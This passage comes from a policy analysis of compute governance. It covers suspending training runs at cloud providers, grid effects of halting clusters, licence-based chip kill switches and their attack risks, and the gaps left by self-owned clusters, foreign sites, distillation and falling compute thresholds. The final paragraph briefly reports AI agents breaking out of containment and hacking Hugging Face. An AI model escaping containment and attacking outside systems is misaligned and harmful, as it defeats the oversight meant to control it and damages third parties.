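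The time taken to correct a mistaken suspension therefore matters far more than how the run is stopped. Large training runs already lose and recover work routinely. The estimate that Erben and colleagues cite for Llama 3, a failure every three hours with a 1% loss of utilisation, implies that each failure wasted about two minutes. To limit the damage, a regulator should guarantee a quick appeal and forbid the provider from deleting checkpoints. Google's two-business-day deadline suits a small customer, but over a weekend it could leave a large run idle for four days, at a cost of $7.3 million.

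The formula leaves out salaries, missed launch dates and any advantage a competitor gains. For a leading developer, these costs could easily exceed the rent.

Stopping a customer based on a single detector alarm would be wasteful. In the earlier example, 30 of 40 alarms were false. If each false alarm stopped a cluster of this size for six hours, the total cost would be about $14 million, while investigating all 40 alarms first would cost $126,000. Heim and colleagues also mention milder measures a provider could use during an investigation, such as slowing the customer's access or reducing the number of chips.

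### Hospitals and power grids

A developer may train its next model and serve its current one from the same account. Suspending that account would cut off everyone who relied on the current model, possibly including hospitals and emergency services. The formula leaves out this harm, which could be greater than the developer's loss.

A provider could suspend training without interrupting public services if it required very large customers to keep the two in separate accounts or projects. A customer might move its training into the services account, but the provider could watch that account for signs of training. Resellers need to separate their customers in a similar way, because suspending a reseller would otherwise cut off everyone it serves.

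Halting a large cluster also removes a large load from the electricity grid. Supply and demand on a grid must balance continuously, and a sudden drop in demand raises both frequency and voltage.

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how data centres in Dominion Energy's area of Virginia dropped about 1,500 megawatts of load on 10 July 2024. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.) Equipment on a transmission line failed and caused six brief dips in voltage within 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls that switched them to backup power after counting three dips. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at that point and didn't return for hours.

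The grid coped well. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and recovered in about four minutes. The voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected some equipment to bring it down. NERC warned that reconnecting such a load too quickly could also cause problems.

A larger loss of demand occurred on 22 July 2026, when data centres in Virginia using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid. PJM, the grid operator there, rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effects on reliability. But the first group of data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect.

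Suspending one run would be much less disruptive. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 38,200 of them draw about 53 megawatts. A site the size of Prometheus might draw about 1,000 megawatts, less than the load that disappeared in 2024. Stopping several such sites at once could remove more load than the 2026 event did. In that case, the provider should warn the grid operator and halt the machines in stages. A 1,000-megawatt site halted evenly over 20 minutes would shed 50 megawatts a minute.

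Grid companies may not be well prepared for this. NERC's May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, found that they generally lacked sufficient procedures for large loads. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data-centre loads by the end of 2026.

### Resuming somewhere else

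The obvious way around a suspension is to resume from a checkpoint with another provider. Blocking transfers during the suspension doesn't help if the developer already keeps copies elsewhere, which is a sensible precaution even for an honest company. Storing and moving a few terabytes costs very little compared with the training run.

If a provider suspended the 90-day run on day 60, the developer would need to rent 38,200 H100s elsewhere for 30 days to finish it, at a cost of about $55 million. Finishing with the first provider would have cost roughly the same, so the extra cost would come mainly from the delay and from finding so much capacity at short notice. Nobody has measured how often an attempt to move a run like this would succeed.

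Suspending a training run in its last month would achieve much less than suspending it in its first week. If the provider stopped the run on day 60, the developer could finish it in another 90 days with about 12,700 H100s, a third of the original number, and many more companies could supply a cluster of that size. The partly trained model might also be useful already.

Other providers could close much of this gap by refusing the same customer, but they would have to know about the suspension and recognise the customer even if it used a new company name. A shared register of large customers could include suspension notices as well as rental records. If the developer had spread the run over several sites from the start, the authority would have to suspend it at all of them at the same time.

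### Chips that need a renewed licence

All of these actions depend on a provider that is willing to carry them out. Some researchers want chips that stop by themselves unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. James Petrie designed the security blocks described earlier for this purpose, and Ansari explains how they would work:

1. A block generates a random number from tiny electrical variations in the chip.
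2. The licensing authority signs a licence that contains this number and an allowance of work.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the chip, and accepts the allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the block disables circuits that the chip needs.

The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. The authority can suspend a run without the operator's cooperation by not issuing new licences.

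The length of the licence determines how quickly a suspension takes effect. With monthly licences, a 90-day run could continue for up to a month, a third of its length, after the authority decided to stop it. Daily licences would stop it sooner but would need more reliable administration. Renewing licences daily for all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, would require issuing about 180 licences a second. If each of 10,000 blocks on a chip needed its own licence, the figure would be 1.8 million a second.

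Renewals would also have to work almost every time. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, a cluster of 38,200 chips would lose a chip about every two and a half days, and each loss would interrupt training. That rate would be tolerable, since ordinary faults are more frequent.

Other designs would put a fixed limit on each chip. The "pause button" proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes chips that halt after a set number of operations, and another option would add a maximum, set by a licence, to the H100's existing counters. But these limits don't cap the training run as a whole, because a developer could spread it over more chips. In the 90-day example, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, and using twice as many chips would halve that number.

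These designs are not ready, since they depend on on-chip metering, which had no working prototype when Ansari reviewed it. Designers would also have to show that an owner with a laboratory couldn't disable Petrie's blocks.

A licensing system would also create a target for attackers. Anyone who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, and the authority could not replace the matching public key, which is permanently built into each chip, unless the designers had included spare keys. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage could take the licensing service offline until the chips' allowances ran out. If that idled the entire 2025 stock of chips, the lost rent would be about $31 million an hour.

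The authority itself could misuse the system, for example by withholding licences from a foreign country during a trade dispute, so buyers abroad would have good reason to prefer chips without it. NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would help hackers and hostile governments. If several countries had to sign each licence, one stolen key would be much less useful. But unless a majority of signatures was enough, any of those countries could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

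## Which AI development would these capabilities miss?

Even if every capability described so far worked perfectly, providers would miss some important AI development. A developer may own its machines, or use a cluster in a country without rules requiring this oversight. It may also train a capable model with fewer operations than the threshold, or improve an existing model without another large training run.

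### Developers that own their machines

Oversight through compute providers works best when one company trains the model and another owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic largely fit this description, and together they had access to about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Oversight works less well for companies that train models on their own chips, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, as well as cloud companies like Amazon and Microsoft when they train their own models.

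A compute provider cannot serve as a check on an AI developer when the two are the same company. If Google trained an undeclared model on its own chips, an identity check would establish only that the customer was Google, and there would be no payments from another company to compare with the usage records. Google would control both the workload and the software that measured it. A regulator's order to suspend the run would also go to Google, which would want the run to continue.

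A regulator could still require a company's cloud division to record in-house work as it records customers' work. This would help catch honest mistakes, or an employee who started a large run without permission. It would do little if senior managers wanted to hide the run, because the cloud division answers to them. The regulator would then need evidence from other sources, such as chip makers' sales records, whistleblowers or its own sensors. Few companies own this much capacity, so the regulator could audit each of them thoroughly, but an audit is much more intrusive than a request for billing records.

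### Clusters in other countries

The five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The other 29%, some of it also American-owned, was equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s. Much of that capacity serves other purposes, but together it would be enough for almost 120 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each.

The owner's nationality also doesn't determine where the chips are. American companies run data centres abroad, and Tencent arranged to use chips in Japan. A law can cover companies by where they are headquartered or by where their machines are, and each choice leaves gaps. For example, most data centres are outside Europe, so a European law limited to local sites would not cover them. American export rules apply to some foreign clusters because of the chips they contain, but not to clusters that a country builds from its own chips.

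### Capable models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said this was true even of some models that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

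The threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, which California's SB 53 also uses, would therefore miss most of the models Anthropic released if applied to each training run separately. A duty triggered by everything a customer rents would still easily cover Anthropic, because its capacity at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 34% utilisation.

"Most" allows exceptions, possibly including the strongest models. Kaplan's statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

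The disclosure also matters for proposed treaties. backslashN argues that it is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring every large cluster, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than their designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. For example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and training methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but he is right that a compute threshold could miss many capable models and still cover the most dangerous ones.

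### How fast a fixed threshold loses reach

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better training methods lower the compute needed for a given level of ability. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, then related each model's capability score to its training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much additional compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods. Its average value was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of:

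e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, because each of the three families had only four models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally at every scale, which they could not test in detail.

Most other estimates are high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual reduction at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year.

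The table applies these rates to a model that takes exactly 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes a 90-day run at 34% utilisation.

| Annual reduction | Operations needed after one year | After two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,200 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,060 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 150 |
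| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 11 |

Eleven chips are unlikely to be able to do the work of 38,200 within two years, so the highest rate probably can't last or doesn't apply to models this large. But even at a sixfold reduction a year, the number of chips needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. After two years, the cluster would draw about 1.5 megawatts instead of 53, which would make it much easier to hide.

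The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. If the sixfold rate held for the following three years, a developer could use about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, or 177 H100s for 90 days, to match what 10^26 would have achieved then. At the threefold rate, it would need about 1,400 H100s for the same period. A fixed threshold can still cover the newest models if leading developers keep increasing their compute, but developers who stay below it will be able to train increasingly capable models.

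### Capability from outside the training run

A developer can also start from a finished model and train it further. If the original training took 10^26 operations and the further training takes 1% as many, the provider would see only 10^24, which about 380 H100s could perform in 90 days. The cumulative total would be above the threshold, but only somebody who knew where the starting weights came from could calculate it. SB 1047 tried to address this with a separate, lower threshold for further training, but a provider would still have had to learn that the customer was using a covered model.

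Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, separates capability from compute even further. Suppose a teacher model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and writes a trillion tokens of training text for a student with 10 billion parameters. At about two operations per parameter to produce a token and six to train on it, the totals are:

teacher's answers: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations

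student's training: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations

Even the sum is less than 0.3% of 10^26. The student may not match its teacher, but it benefits from the far larger computation that produced the teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their estimate. If the student's developer bought the answers through an ordinary online service, its compute provider would see only the second, smaller number.

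Developers can also distill models made in other countries. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from. If so, rules for American developers would have some effect on AI development in foreign clusters that American regulators can't monitor.

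Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work with other copies of itself. These methods do not change the weights, so they add nothing to the model's training compute. Writing a million tokens while working on one difficult problem would take the teacher model above about 2 × 10^17 operations, or roughly 17 minutes on an H100 at 20% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a provider that counted only chips would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

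### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. The EU already uses 10^25 FLOPs, and so does a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he says the threshold is about 100 times below leading models. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold. But Sacks is right that a lower threshold would affect more companies.

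The next table divides the world's 2025 stock of chips into clusters just large enough to reach each threshold in 90 days. It assumes that each cluster has a different customer, that a thorough check costs $78,500, as before, and that a detector persistently misjudges 3% of honest customers.

| Threshold | H100s needed | Maximum number of customers | Cost of checking them all | Customers wrongly flagged |
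|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 38,200 | 410 | $32 million | 12 |
| 10^25 | 3,820 | 4,100 | $320 million | 120 |
| 10^24 | 382 | 41,000 | $3.2 billion | 1,200 |

The actual numbers would again be much lower, but the burden would grow with time. Like Seferis and Fist's speed limit, the threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. If the world's stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold a year, the maximum number of customers would rise about 16-fold each year. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold for a year or two before the checks reached ordinary businesses.

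### Revising the threshold regularly

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The legislature would then have to act on the recommendations. At a sixfold annual rate, the threshold would drift that much between revisions even if the legislature acted promptly every year. SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace its thresholds by regulation, which would probably have been quicker.

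A review could also raise the threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the aim is to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that cheaper computing could bring more companies within the law's scope. A threshold that follows the frontier would rise as leading developers used more compute, which would limit the number of checks and false alarms, but a threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability would have to fall. Legislators need to choose between these aims because a single threshold cannot serve both.

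### Counting a developer's total compute

A rule could instead apply to all the compute a developer uses, including for experiments, further training and inference. Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research supports this approach. Like SB 1047's trigger for cluster operators, the rule would need only rental records, so there would be no classifier to wrongly flag customers for training. However, customers that only run inference would also face the checks. The extra cost per customer would be small unless regulators also wanted to know what each chip-hour was used for.

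In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log the chip-hours, purpose, user and model for every workload, and publish audited totals. They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for a public report on a company's priorities, but not for finding a single run. At the end of 2025, 6% of OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to 102,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days.

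Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and promises access for outside evaluators. A new California bill would go further and cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*). A provider could confirm a laboratory's total compute but not that share, because it would have to know the purpose of each experiment.

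Total compute is also a poor way to identify small developers that match the abilities of older models with less compute. A company with 1,060 H100s would look unremarkable beside OpenAI even if it could reproduce a model that had required 38,200 of them two years earlier.

### Placing duties on developers as well

Developers know things that providers cannot see, including which model they started from, whose outputs they trained on and how well the result performs. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage risks, and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment.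 Such tests could find a dangerous model however few operations its training used. They would also cost small developers more relative to their income and, like detectors, can wrongly flag harmless models.

Developers could also report a measure closer to capability than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems. A provider could not measure loss without the customer's model and data, so this limit would depend on measurements from developers or their auditors.

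Reporting rules also have gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer that wants to hide a model can also leave it out of its reports. Provider records can reveal the omission if the run was large and on rented machines, but not if the model was small or the developer owned the chips.
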